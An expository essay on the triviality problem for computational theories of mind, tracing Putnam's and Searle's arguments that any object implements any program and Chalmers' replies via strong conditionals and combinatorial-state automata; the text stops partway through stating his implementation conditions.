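# Chalmers' combinatorial-state automata and the triviality problem for computational accounts of experience

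## Why does it matter what a physical system computes?

Computational theories of mind hold that a mind is related to a brain roughly as a running program is related to the machine that runs it. In the strongest versions, running the right program is enough, so anything that ran it would think and feel, whether it was made of neurons, silicon chips or water pipes. Such a theory requires that there be a fact about which programs a given object runs. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that there is no useful fact of this kind, because almost any object can count as running almost any program. John Searle argued for a similar conclusion two years later. David Chalmers replied that the programs relevant to minds have states with many parts that can vary separately, and that very few objects have the causal structure to run them.

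Phenomenal states, or experiences, are the hardest mental states for a computational theory to capture. They are states that there is "something it is like" to be in, in Thomas Nagel's (1974) phrase, such as feeling pain or seeing red. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, distinguishes them from psychological states such as belief and learning, which we can characterize by what they do. For example, someone has learned a phone number if an earlier encounter with it left them able to dial it. It is much less clear that pain consists only of wincing, complaining and avoiding hot stoves, together with whatever inner states produce that behavior.

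There are two ways to tie pain to computation. One is to say that being in pain just is running a certain computation. Chalmers takes the other. He doubts that pain can be defined that way, but he thinks that whatever runs the right computation will in fact be in pain, because experience depends on the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts and not on their material. On both views, running the computation is enough for pain, so it matters a good deal what counts as running it.

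### Abstract machines and physical ones

The mathematical theory of computation, which Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others developed in the 1930s, is about abstract objects. A Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite list of rules, has no weight or other physical properties, just as a number has none. Mathematicians can prove what it will do, but no theorem about Turing machines determines which physical systems are running one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* therefore distinguishes abstract computation from concrete computation, which happens in laptops and perhaps in brains.

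A physical system implements an abstract computation when it runs that computation, and a theory of implementation has to state the conditions under which this happens. Being possible to simulate on a computer is not enough. Programs can model rivers, ecosystems and planetary orbits quite well, but it does not follow that a river computes anything. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, complained that because the mathematics and the electronics were both very good, people assumed somebody had done the philosophical work of connecting them, though as far as he could tell nobody had.

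### A two-state example

The simplest abstract machine on which to try out a theory of implementation is the finite-state automaton, or FSA. It consists of a finite list of states and a set of rules for which state follows which. The states are bare labels with no inner structure. In some FSAs the next state also depends on an input, and the machine produces an output, so that each rule has the form (S, I) → (S′, O): in state S with input I, go to state S′ and produce output O. Others have no inputs or outputs at all. About the smallest one that does anything has two states, A and B, and two rules:

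A → B  
B → A

Started in A, it goes ABABAB and never stops.

A car's blinking turn signal implements this automaton. The circuit is in condition *a* when the bulb is lit and condition *b* when it is dark. No two flashes are physically identical, so *a* and *b* each cover an enormous number of exact physical states. Some such grouping is unavoidable because ordinary physics gives the circuit uncountably many states, while the automaton has two.

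Generalizing from the turn signal gives what Peter Godfrey-Smith named the simple mapping account of implementation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the account itself to papers that Putnam published in the 1960s. A physical system implements a computation, on this account, just in case

- there is a mapping *f* that assigns groups of the system's physical states to the formal states of the computation, and
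- for every formal transition S → S′, if the system is in a physical state *p* with *f*(*p*) = S, it then goes into a physical state *q* with *f*(*q*) = S′.

The simple mapping account requires the physical transitions to mirror the formal ones under some mapping. This causes a problem because the account doesn't limit which physical states we may group together. The Encyclopedia's example is a rock in the morning sun, whose temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and then T+3. If we assign T and T+2 to state A, and T+1 and T+3 to state B, the rock goes through ABAB during that time. On the simple mapping account, it has therefore implemented the same automaton as the turn signal.

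The rock qualifies on the simple account of implementation. One could object that the sun causes the rock's changes, or that the rock would have done something else at dusk, and philosophers have built stricter accounts on both objections. Putnam's argument extends the same freedom of grouping to every FSA without inputs and outputs, however large. If a rock implements whatever automaton a human brain implements, that is a much bigger problem than a rock implementing a two-state cycle, at least for anyone who thinks that implementing the brain's automaton is enough for having a mind.

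### Computational sufficiency and the rock in pain

The triviality problem threatens the thesis of computational sufficiency. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) states it as the claim that, for some class of automata, anything that implements a member of the class has a mind. Many people make the same claim about particular mental states, for example that anything that implements an automaton in one class is in pain, and in another class, sees red.

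Computational functionalism holds that mental states are what they are because of their functional roles, and that these roles are computational. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes it as "probably the dominant view amongst computer scientists." If implementing the right automaton is sufficient for experience, then a silicon machine could have experiences without any biology.

Sufficiency is a stronger claim than that computation can describe what brains do. Chalmers illustrates the difference with digestion. On his account, every physical system implements some computation, including a stomach. But a desktop workstation could implement the same computation without digesting anything, so running the computation is not what makes the process digestion. A defender of sufficiency has to say that pain is different, and that running the right computation is what makes a process pain.

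Now put that together with the rock:

1. There is a computation, call it P, such that any system that implements P is in pain.
2. This rock implements P.
3. So this rock is in pain.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so if the rock is not in pain, at least one premise is false. A triviality argument supports the second premise, that the rock implements P, and makes the same claim about nearly every other object and every other computation. Anyone who accepts it must either give up sufficiency or accept an extreme panpsychism in which rocks and nearly everything else have minds. Putnam gave up sufficiency. Chalmers instead rejects the second premise, because he thinks the kind of mapping Putnam constructs is too weak to count as implementation. On a proper definition, he argues, the rock does not implement P.

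Accepting panpsychism would not rescue the theory, for a reason Shagrir gives in *Computation, implementation, cognition*. If every object implements every computation, then a human brain does too, and each of us should have all possible minds at once. A dental patient, for example, may be in pain before an injection and comfortable after it. On the trivial reading of implementation, the patient's brain implements, both before and after the injection, P and whatever computation suffices for comfort. The computation therefore cannot explain the change, and explaining such changes was a large part of the theory's purpose. The weaker claim that pain *requires* running P also becomes trivial, because everything meets that requirement.

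### How the debate unfolded

The idea is older than the works by Putnam and Searle that made it famous. In the 1970s Ian Hinckfuss suggested that so much happens at the microscopic level in a pail of water in the sun that the water might, under a suitable labeling, realize the functional organization of a human being. William Lycan published the example in 1981. Putnam turned the idea into something like a theorem, with a detailed proof, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). He was arguing against computational functionalism, a position he had done more than anyone to establish, beginning with his papers of the 1960s. In March 1990, in his presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association, Searle said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the day, because somewhere in the wall there is a pattern of molecule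 movements with the same formal structure as the program.

Chalmers wrote his replies in 1992 and 1993, but the last of them took almost two decades to come out. *On implementing a computation* appeared first, in *Minds and Machines* in 1994. The paper on rocks, which deals with Putnam's proof in detail, followed in *Synthese* in 1996. The broadest, *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, circulated for years as a technical report until the *Journal of Cognitive Science* published it in 2011–12, with a symposium of twelve commentators and a reply by Chalmers. Because so many people had already cited the paper, he left the text unchanged except for one added footnote.

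The question has since returned in the debate over whether AI systems could be conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) classifies objections to that possibility and lists triviality as a separate entry. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) concede that the objection succeeds against any view on which an object runs whatever computation a freely chosen mapping assigns to it, but they deny that it refutes views that tie experience to a system's causal organization.

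### Three questions about implementation

Much of this literature is hard to follow because people who disagree about implementation are often answering different questions. There are at least three:

- Is implementation non-trivial? That is, do most objects fail to implement most computations?
- Is it objective? Does the object alone settle whether it implements a given computation, or does somebody's interpretation have to help?
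- Does it fix one experience and no other? Given everything an object implements, does it follow which experience the object has, if it has any?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not require answering yes to the others. Searle is the clearest example. He thinks one can probably block the result that everything runs every program by tightening the definition of computation, for instance by requiring causal relations among program states, or programmability. But he thinks a deeper problem would remain, because even a computation that very few objects could run would be something people assign to the physics rather than discover in it. He therefore more or less grants that implementation could be non-trivial, but denies that it is objective.

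Chalmers affirms both, and it doesn't trouble him that one object implements many computations at once. His own desktop machine was running the text editor Emacs and a clock program at the same time, along with various parts of each. An observer's interests determine which of these computations the observer talks about, but not whether the machine implements them. Shagrir accepts that Chalmers has answered the objection that a rock implements every finite-state automaton. He worries instead that a single physical system could implement two complex automata through the same voltages, and so have an experience of a red ball and an experience of a blue one at the same moment. That worry would remain however demanding and objective the conditions for implementation were.

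Suppose a logic gate puts out +5 volts when both of its inputs are at +5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The gate computes AND if we read +5 volts as "true", and OR if we read 0 volts as "true". *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses this example to argue that computational structure is always structure for an observer, and so cannot ground consciousness. The example seems too weak to support that conclusion. Swapping the two labels never turns the gate into an exclusive-or gate, which gives "true" when exactly one input is true, so the gate cannot compute just anything. And it is a fact about the gate that it fits AND under one labeling and OR under the other, whether or not anyone is reading it. Ma and Kanai make a related point about a transistor. Engineers choose which voltage to call "1", but once the voltage ranges are set, the device determines which of them switches the next component.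 The gate does show that there may be no *single* computation that a physical system performs, which is awkward if the computation is supposed to determine the experience.

### Calculators and pain

For most purposes, it does no harm if what a system computes depends partly on an observer. A pocket calculator adds because people read certain shapes on its display as numerals and certain internal voltages as digits. If someone worked out a different scheme on which the same button presses computed some other function, the owner could still use the calculator to add up a shopping bill. Searle says much the same of any computer bought in a store, because the user supplies the interpretation and we know who the user is. He compares computers to chairs. We might find natural objects with the right shape to sit on, but an object functions as a chair only relative to someone who uses it or regards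 it as one.

It is very hard to think of pain as something that depends on who describes the brain. Someone with a broken leg is in pain whether or not anybody has a scheme for describing their neurons. Suppose two scientists map the same brain onto two different automata, only one of which is of the kind that suffices for pain. It would be strange if whether the leg hurts depended on which scientist one asks. There is also a threat of circularity. If a brain ran a computation only relative to an interpreter, and had a mind only by running that computation, the interpreter's mind would need an interpreter as well. None of this requires pain to have sharp boundaries. There may be no definite answer in borderline cases, such as someone just coming round from an anesthetic, but that is different from the answer changing with the describer.

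This limits how a defender of sufficiency can reply to Putnam. The quickest reply is that the warming rock's states are gerrymandered, because grouping T with T+2 is unnatural in a way that grouping all the lit states of a bulb is not. Chalmers does not rely on this reply. He points out that if having a mind is an objective matter, the line between natural and unnatural groupings must be objective too, and he does not see an objective line that would work. He instead looks for the fault in what the rock would do under other conditions.

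## How could a rock run every program, and do counterfactuals rule it out?

Putnam's theorem is that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton", as Giunti (2017) quotes it in *What is a physical realization*. Realization is Putnam's word for implementation. An open system is one that outside influences such as light, heat and gravity can reach, which in practice means nearly any object. Putnam proved the theorem for finite-state automata without inputs or outputs, and argued for a weaker result about automata that have them.

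### Putnam's construction

The proof starts from a premise about physics, the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, which holds that no ordinary system is ever in the same total state twice. A total state is the system's physical makeup in perfect detail. Radiation and gravity from natural clocks outside a rock constantly reach it, so something in it is at least slightly different at 12:05 than at noon, though the rock may look the same. Chalmers is not sure the principle holds everywhere, because signals from several sources could cancel out. He accepts it anyway, since a theorem about every system that never repeats a total state would be bad enough.

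Suppose we divide a rock's history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals. Let s1 be the collection of all total states the rock passes through from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01, let s2 be the collection for the next minute, and so on up to s7. Because no total state ever recurs, the rock's total state at each moment in this period belongs to exactly one of these collections.

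The aim is to make the rock run the turn signal's two-state automaton, which over seven steps goes through ABABABA. Putnam groups the interval states as follows:

a = s1 or s3 or s5 or s7  
b = s2 or s4 or s6

He then maps *a* to A and *b* to B.

| Interval begins | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval state | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
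| Group | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| Formal state | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The same method works for any other inputless FSA. Suppose the rules are P → Q, Q → R and R → Q. If the automaton starts in P, it goes through PQRQRQR, so we map s1 to P, s2, s4 and s6 to Q, and s3, s5 and s7 to R. For an automaton that takes a billion steps, we cut the seven minutes into a billion slices. If we had the full list of states that an automaton for a human brain goes through in those seven minutes, we could label the rock's slices with those states in the same way.

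Chalmers thinks some readers misread Putnam's argument when they complain that its states change with time, as if *a* meant one thing at noon and another at 12:02. The times only pick out a set of physical conditions, so if the rock somehow got into one of the s1 conditions at midnight, it would be in s1 then.

The triviality argument requires only that the rock pass through a series of states that never repeats. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, shows this by replacing Putnam's arbitrary open system with a machine that only counts upward forever.

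### Searle's wall

Searle gave much less detail for his claim that the wall behind him was running WordStar. He relied on the large number of moving molecules in the wall, and added that a big enough wall would run any program, including whatever program the brain runs.

Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, points out that Searle simply asserted this, and that Jack Copeland supplied a proof in 1996. Copeland noticed that the proof was essentially an old one in new notation. In the 1920s Bertrand Russell held that physics tells us only about the world's structure, the pattern of relations among things, and not what the things are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that if a collection has enough members, we can always define relations among them with any pattern we like. Saying that the world has a certain structure therefore tells us little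 more than that it contains enough things. Likewise, if we may define the relevant states and relations however we like, saying that a wall has the structure of WordStar tells us little more than that the wall is big.

Chalmers answers Searle in the same way as Putnam. Even if we can pair the movements in the wall with the states of WordStar, the wall almost certainly would not behave as the program requires under other conditions. A user of WordStar who typed a K instead of a J would have got a K on the screen. Nothing in Searle's pairing gives us a reason to think that the wall's molecules would have moved in the corresponding way. (This reply leaves alone Searle's deeper worry about observers.)

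### What the rock would have done

A theory of implementation contains statements such as "if the system is in *a*, it goes into *b*", which can be read in two ways. On the weak reading, which logicians call a material conditional, the statement means only that *b* followed every time the system was in *a* during the period considered. Chalmers argues that implementation requires what he calls a strong conditional, which means that whenever the system is in *a*, however it got there, it will go into *b*. The connection has to be lawful, so a coincidence that holds throughout the period is not enough.

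Putnam's rock fails this requirement even for the transitions it actually makes. Suppose a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03. Until then the rock was in s3, and therefore in *a*. In the shade it would have entered a slightly cooler total state that is probably in none of the seven collections, so *b* would not have followed. The construction describes only the rock's behavior in the conditions that actually occurred. Putnam relied on the rock's exposure to its surroundings to guarantee that it never repeats a state, but that exposure also makes its transitions unreliable.

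Putnam argues that the rock's being in *a* causes it to go into *b*. He imagines a mathematically omniscient being who knows that the rock is in *a* at a certain time and knows the conditions at its boundary. The being could work out the rock's exact state and then calculate everything it does next. But the being would also need the boundary conditions at later times, so it would have to know about the cloud in advance. Chalmers objects that this information is illegitimate. If we can fix everything that will hit the rock during the next minute, it is not very interesting that the rock's next state is fixed too.

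The other failure concerns transitions that never take place. Consider an automaton with four rules:

A → B  
B → A  
C → D  
D → A

If the automaton starts in A, it alternates between A and B and never reaches C or D. Putnam's method therefore assigns no physical states to C or D. We could assign unused rock states to them, but we would have no reason to believe that the ones we called C would lead to the ones we called D. On the weak reading, the rule C → D would still be true, because the rock is never in C and so never breaks the rule. Chalmers credits Joseph O'Rourke with the observation that Putnam's rock reflects only a trace of the automaton, meaning the list of states it goes through on one run. A given run never reaches most of the instructions in a useful program, such as a word processor's printing routine when the user doesn't print anything.

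Chalmers therefore amends the definition. A physical system implements an inputless FSA during a period just in case

- there is a mapping *f* from physical states of the system *onto* the formal states of the FSA, so that every formal state has at least one physical state assigned to it, and
- for every formal transition P → Q, if the system is in a physical state *p* with *f*(*p*) = P, this causes it to go into a physical state *q* with *f*(*q*) = Q.

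The conditionals in the definition are strong ones, and they cover every transition in the FSA's specification, whether or not it occurs.

Putnam had anticipated an objection based on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been otherwise. He considered the counterfactual "if the system had not been in *a*, it would not have gone into *b*". On David Lewis's well-known analysis, its truth depends on which possible worlds are most similar to ours, and Putnam thought that similarity among worlds was even vaguer than the notion he was trying to explain. Putnam's point seems fair, but Chalmers doesn't need this counterfactual. His conditionals require *b* to follow *a* in all circumstances, or perhaps most, regardless of how similar those circumstances are to the actual ones. He compares them to the law of gravity, which would not be a law if it held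 only from 12:00 to 12:07 today.

The phrase "perhaps most" leaves some vagueness. Chalmers allows that the definition might exclude extraordinary circumstances, and it probably has to, because a laptop at the bottom of the sea also stops following its program. Some cases will be borderline, but a passing cloud is an ordinary circumstance, and Putnam's rock fails to follow its program when one passes.

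Bishop responds with a weaker claim, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of a given run. He argues that this is enough to cause trouble for a computational account of phenomenal states, and he does not try to defend the stronger result that every open system implements every automaton. His argument works only if experience depends solely on what a system does, and not on what it would have done in other circumstances. Whether that is true is a separate dispute.

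### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that his own two objections are fairly easy to meet by restricting the theorem to systems that contain two simple parts.

Chalmers defines a *clock* as a subsystem that reliably goes through a sequence of different states whatever the environment does. Ordinary clocks come close, and he suggests that patterns of radioactive decay might qualify. A *dial* is a subsystem with as many different states as we need that stays in whichever state it is put in. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial. He proves that every physical system containing a clock and a dial implements every inputless FSA, even when implementation requires satisfying the strong conditionals.

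The proof goes like this:

1. Write the physical state of the system as [i, j], where i is the state of the clock and j is the position of the dial. The clock advances and the dial stays put, so [1, j] reliably leads to [2, j], then [3, j], and so on.
2. Suppose the dial is at 1 on the actual run. Map [1, 1] to the FSA's starting state, [2, 1] to the state that follows it, [3, 1] to the one after that, and continue.
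3. If some formal state has not come up, choose one and map [1, 2] to it. Map [2, 2], [3, 2] and so on to the states that follow.
4. If formal states are still missing, do the same with dial position 3, and carry on until there are none left. Each new position covers at least one new state, so an FSA with m states needs at most m positions.
5. For each formal state, group together all the physical states mapped to it.

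For the four-rule automaton above, two dial positions are enough:

| | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 | Clock 4 | Clock 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B | A |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B | A |

The physical group for A contains [1, 1], [3, 1], [5, 1], [3, 2] and [5, 2], along with later entries. From any of these, one tick of the clock takes the system to an entry marked B. The system never actually reaches C, but if someone had turned the dial to 2 at the start, it would have been in C, then D, then A. So the unused transitions now correspond to something in the physics, and a passing cloud does not affect the used ones because the clock is reliable.

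The last state of the clock has no successor. Chalmers handles this problem by assuming a clock with infinitely many states, which he thinks most continuous systems probably contain.

Giunti cites Chalmers' paper for the verdict that Putnam's and Searle's arguments are both "clearly flawed", though he adds that they show how badly we need a precise account of realization. The verdict is right about Putnam's proof, but Chalmers says that the repaired argument preserves Putnam's result in only a slightly weakened form, since most physical systems probably contain a clock and a dial. So for inputless FSAs, counterfactuals do not rule out a rock that has both.

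Chalmers concludes that inputless FSAs are the wrong kind of automaton for describing a mind. Every state in one has exactly one successor, so its whole structure consists of unbranching sequences of states, each of which ends in a loop and may join others on the way. A wind-up toy has that much structure. But what a person does next depends on what they see and hear, and they would have done something else if they had seen or heard something different.

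A person who is blind, deaf and paralyzed is an awkward case for this view, because they may receive almost no input and produce no output, yet surely have a mind. Chalmers replies that such a person still implements an automaton with inputs if we draw its boundary further in. Stimulating the visual cortex would change the person's internal state in interesting ways, even though the damaged eyes never supply that stimulation.

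### Adding inputs and outputs

Putnam accepted that his theorem does not extend to FSAs with inputs and outputs. To implement one, a system must be able to receive inputs and produce outputs, and we are not free to map these however we like. For example, a rock that prints nothing is not a printer, however we label its internal states. For these automata, Putnam argued for a weaker claim, that a system implements the automaton if its outputs depend on its inputs in the right way, whatever happens inside it.

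That would still be a serious result, because if the right inputs and outputs were always enough to implement the right automaton, the inner states of functionalism would add nothing. Putnam concluded that functionalism, if it were correct, would imply behaviorism, the view that to be in a mental state is just to be disposed to behave in certain ways. Philosophers had turned to functionalism partly because behaviorism ignores what happens between the stimulus and the response.

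His argument uses the same grouping as before, and Chalmers again objects that it covers only the inputs that actually arrived. A clock and a dial don't help this time. For example, suppose an automaton has two states, Even and Odd, and tracks whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s. A 0 leaves its state alone and a 1 switches it. If a clock is in state 5, which we have mapped to Even, it will go into state 6 whatever the input is. We would need to map state 6 to Even if the input is 0 and to Odd if the input is 1, but we can map it to only one of them.

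The trick would work if different inputs always left the system in different states, and Chalmers notes that this is not hard to arrange. He calls the extra part an *input memory*, a subsystem that goes into a distinct state for every possible series of inputs. A roll of paper that receives one mark per input would do. We can now map each record to whatever state the automaton would be in after those inputs:

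| Inputs recorded | none | 0 | 1 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal state | Even | Even | Odd | Even | Odd | Odd | Even |

Adding a 1 to any record mapped to Even gives a record mapped to Odd. Every other combination of state and input also leads to the correct next state, including combinations that never occur, so the strong conditionals hold for all the state changes. A dial supplies physical states to map to any formal states that the automaton can't reach from its starting state. In 1996 Chalmers concluded that every system with an input memory and a dial implements every FSA that has the same input-output dependencies.

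He illustrated the trouble with two machines. One outputs zero whatever it receives. The other receives a number and calculates exhaustively whether it is prime, but outputs zero at every step and zero at the end, whatever the result. Nobody could tell the two apart from the outside. If we give the simple machine a dial and a roll of paper, it seems to implement the prime-tester.

Suppose the number is 91 and the prime-tester tries one divisor per step, beginning with 2. On the sixth step it tries 7 and finds that 7 divides 91 exactly. By then the simple machine has recorded "91" followed by six blanks, and the mapping assigns that record to the formal state "7 divides it". Whoever wrote the mapping had to do the division, because the simple machine did none.

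In Chalmers' example, each person carries a video camera to record the inputs and a dial in a pocket. The result would then mean that any two people who behave alike in all circumstances have the same mental states. Chalmers thought the need for these devices was little comfort to a functionalist. Panpsychism was no longer a threat, because most objects don't behave in the right way, but functionalism had come very close to behaviorism.

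### The 2012 correction and lookup tables

In his 2012 reply to the symposium on his long-delayed paper, Chalmers said the input-memory result had been a mistake. A system implements one of these automata only if its state and input together cause both its next state and its output. The states of the input memory do not cause the outputs, since a separate mechanism prints the simple machine's zeros and would go on printing them if someone tore up the roll of paper. So the simple machine does not implement the prime-tester.

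Chalmers had come close to this in 1996, when he remarked that the recorder is causally irrelevant to what the system does and wondered whether requiring causal relevance would exclude it. He hesitated because some automata output zero despite complex calculations. The calculation in a genuine prime-tester makes no difference to the output either, so too strict a condition would exclude it along with the fakes. The 2012 correction avoids this problem only if a state can cause an output without making a difference to what the output is. That seems reasonable, because if either of two switches would have turned on the same lamp, the one somebody pressed still caused it to light.

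The correction does not seem to deal with giant lookup tables, which Ned Block made famous in 1981. Such a table is a tree of possible input histories with an output listed for each one. Each input moves the machine along one branch, and the machine produces the output it finds there. Its place in the tree records every input so far, so it works as an input memory, but here the record does cause the output. A table that lists a zero after every history therefore still seems to implement the prime-tester, though a zero-printing machine with a roll of paper does not. A table with the outputs of a human being would implement whatever FSA describes that person.

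Nobody could build such a lookup table. With ten possible inputs at each step, a table covering a hundred steps would need more than 10^100 entries, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Chalmers is not sure whether a finite table would count, since its transitions fail once it reaches the outer edge of the tree, but he points out that a human being with a finite lifetime may have the same problem. He finds it troubling that even an infinite lookup table would be as conscious as we are merely because it implements an FSA that we also implement.

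### The minimization argument

Chalmers gives another argument that functionalism about FSAs comes close to behaviorism. It doesn't use an input memory, so the 2012 correction doesn't affect it.

It relies on a standard result about finite automata. If two states of an automaton would lead to the same outputs for every possible series of future inputs, we can merge them without changing its behavior. Merging all such states leaves the smallest automaton that behaves this way. Wolfram Science's *Finite automata* notes that the Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that a unique minimal automaton always exists. Every state of the prime-tester leads only to zeros, so all its states merge into one, leaving the zero-printing machine.

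The other premise is a principle about which automaton matters when a system implements several. Suppose a system implements both F and G, either of which is enough to produce its behavior, and that G itself implements F. Then, according to the principle, the system's cognitive properties come from F, because whatever G adds is just a detail of how the system runs F. The argument is then short:

1. Any two systems that behave alike in all circumstances implement the same minimal FSA.
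2. By the principle, each system's cognitive properties come from that minimal FSA.
3. So any two systems that behave alike in all circumstances have the same cognitive properties.

To avoid the conclusion, we have to reject either the principle or the idea that minds depend on FSAs. The principle is less crude than the prime-tester example suggests. Minimization removes only inner differences that could never affect behavior under any future inputs. If I silently count sheep, you could ask me an hour later what I was doing, and my answer would depend on the counting, so minimization preserves the counting. But it does remove any difference in how two people arrive at the same answers to every possible question, and a computational theory of experience should at least allow such a difference to matter.

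Chalmers leaves open the possibility of rejecting the principle, but he thinks the problem lies with FSAs. An FSA's states are bare labels, which cannot express that a brain has many interacting parts, so he wants automata whose states also have parts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that philosophers have assumed such stricter constraints would avoid the triviality arguments, and asks whether stronger versions of those arguments could arise against these constraints.

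### How much do strong conditionals exclude?

Defenders of strong conditionals can use a counting argument to answer the worry, raised by the clock and the dial, that these conditionals achieve almost nothing. The automata that a given system could implement under strong conditionals are a vanishingly small fraction of those it could implement if we could rearrange its causal structure as needed.

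Consider a device with ten states that receives a 0 or a 1 at each step. A table with twenty entries, one for each pair of state and input, gives its next state. Each entry can be any of the ten states, so there are 10^20 possible tables, and the device follows only one of them. We can relabel its states in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, so if we leave the inputs alone, it implements at most that many of the ten-state automata, or about one in 28 trillion. If we also group states together to get automata with fewer than ten states, the fraction stays below one in a billion, and it falls further as devices get larger.

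This is consistent with the result about clocks and dials. A clock and a dial with a million joint states will implement every fairly small inputless FSA, at least until the clock runs out, but only a tiny fraction of those with a million states. The large automata vastly outnumber the small ones, so they largely determine the fraction implemented overall.

If we describe a human brain as 86 billion neurons, each either firing or not, it has 2 to the power of 86 billion possible states. But a one-kilogram rock has more than 10^25 atoms, so even if each atom could be in only two conditions, the rock would have vastly more states than that. An automaton for the brain is therefore small relative to the rock, and counting states doesn't assure us that the rock doesn't implement it. If the automaton is an FSA without inputs, the clock-and-dial proof shows that the rock probably does implement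 it.

The count also needs a fixed list of physical states. Classical physics gives an object a continuum of exact states, so there is no total to take a fraction of until we decide how finely to divide them. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* includes among its objections the related reply that triviality returns, despite the appeal to counterfactuals, if we may define the states freely.

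Even so, excluding nearly all automata would be good enough for many purposes. An engineer who wants to know whether a circuit can run a certain controller can ignore the few million irrelevant automata that the circuit also implements. This would not satisfy someone who thinks each object should implement only one computation, or very few, but it isn't obvious why implementation should meet a standard that an ordinary desktop computer fails.

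A computational theory of experience needs to assign the right automata to each object, and the fraction of automata it excludes doesn't show whether it does. Suppose strong conditionals exclude all but one in a trillion trillion automata for some rock, and one of those remaining is sufficient for pain. If computational sufficiency is true, the rock is still in pain. Or suppose the automata that remain for the dental patient's brain include one for pain and one for comfort. Learning how many others we had excluded wouldn't help.

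Schweizer thinks it is a mistake to try to restrict implementation. He is willing to accept that a bucket of water implements the same formal architecture as a human mind, because he denies that implementing it is sufficient for having a mind. He points out that geology has no comparable rule for when a mass of rock becomes a tectonic plate. On his view, being a mind is a matter of degree across many capacities, such as using language and planning, and a bucket has none of these for a computational theory to explain. This is quite persuasive about cognition, where we can start from what a system visibly does, but less so about pain, because someone who is paralyzed but awake during surgery may show no relevant capacity and still be in agony.

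*Computation in Context* (2024) reviews the replies to Putnam and Searle and finds no clear winner. It proposes that a system implements a computation only relative to a way of regarding the system that is salient in the context, and that once this way is fixed, there is little reason to think computation trivial. That might suit an engineer describing a circuit, but whether a patient is in pain during surgery doesn't depend on which way of regarding the brain is salient to the surgeons.

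## What is a combinatorial-state automaton, and what does it take to implement one?

Chalmers traced the trouble with finite-state automata to their states, which are labels with no internal structure. The total state of a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) is instead a list of values, or vector, with one value for each component, much as a chess position is a list of what stands on each of the 64 squares. Chalmers calls each of these values a substate. Chalmers (1994) first published an account of implementation for CSAs and claimed it was general enough to cover every other discrete kind of computation.

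### The parts of the automaton

To specify a CSA, we have to give

- a state vector [S1, S2, ..., Sn], in which each component can take a finite number of values,
- an input vector and an output vector, if the automaton has inputs and outputs,
- for each component of the state vector, a rule that gives its next value from the old state vector and the input vector, and
- a similar rule for each component of the output vector.

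A rule may depend on the whole old state, but it usually depends on only a few components. In the Game of Life, for example, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead, a cell's next value depends on its own current value and those of its eight neighbors. Turing machines also fit the format. Chalmers uses one component for the internal state of the machine's head and one for each square of the tape. Each square's component records the symbol written there and whether the head is on that square. He allows state vectors to be infinitely long, though he thinks a tape of 10^200 squares would be plenty for anything in cognitive science.

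A very small CSA has two components, each with the value 0 or 1, and no inputs or outputs. Its rules are:

new first = old second  
new second = old first XOR old second

XOR is the exclusive-or mentioned earlier, which gives 1 when exactly one of the two values is 1. There are four total states, so we can list everything the automaton does:

| Old state | New first | New second | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
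| 01 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 01 |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 00 |

Started in 01, it cycles through 01, 11 and 10 forever. Started in 00, it stays there.

If we call these four states A, B, C and D in the order of the table, we get an FSA with the rules A → B, B → C, C → A and D → D. Every finite CSA has a corresponding FSA, so finite CSAs can't compute anything that FSAs can't. Chalmers prefers CSAs because they impose much stricter conditions on a physical system and give a more informative description of how the system works.

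The extra information concerns how the parts depend on one another. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) treats the FSA and the CSA as two levels of description, which differ only in that the CSA encodes each global state in the states of the subsystems. The same FSA can have quite different encodings. Suppose an FSA simply cycles through four states. Two ways to encode it are:

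00 → 01 → 11 → 10 → 00  
00 → 01 → 10 → 11 → 00

In the first encoding, at each step the first component copies the second, and the second becomes the opposite of the first. In the second encoding, the second component flips at every step, and the first flips only when the second is 1. An engineer would have to wire these two machines differently, although both have the same FSA description.

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* treats the choice of logic gates as a further level beneath the CSA. A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute the same functions as a circuit made only of NAND gates. A CSA with one component for each stored value would be the same for both circuits, but a more detailed CSA with a component for every gate would differ between them.

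### Chalmers' conditions

On Chalmers' definition, a physical system implements a CSA just in case

1. we can decompose its internal states into substates [s1, s2, ..., sn], with a distinct physical region for each component,
2. there is a mapping from the physical substates of each region to the values of the corresponding component, along with similar mappings for inputs and outputs, and
3. for every transition of the CSA, if the system is in a state and receives an input that map to the transition's old state and input, this causes it to go into a state and produce an output that map to the new state and output.

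The first clause contains the independence condition. Each component must have its own limited region, which contains all the physical differences that determine the component's value. We should only have to look at the third region to find the value of the third component.

The mapping in the second clause can group many physical states together, as it did for the turn signal. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) writes the requirement that physical transitions mirror formal ones as an equation:

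Π(F(x)) = G(Π(x))

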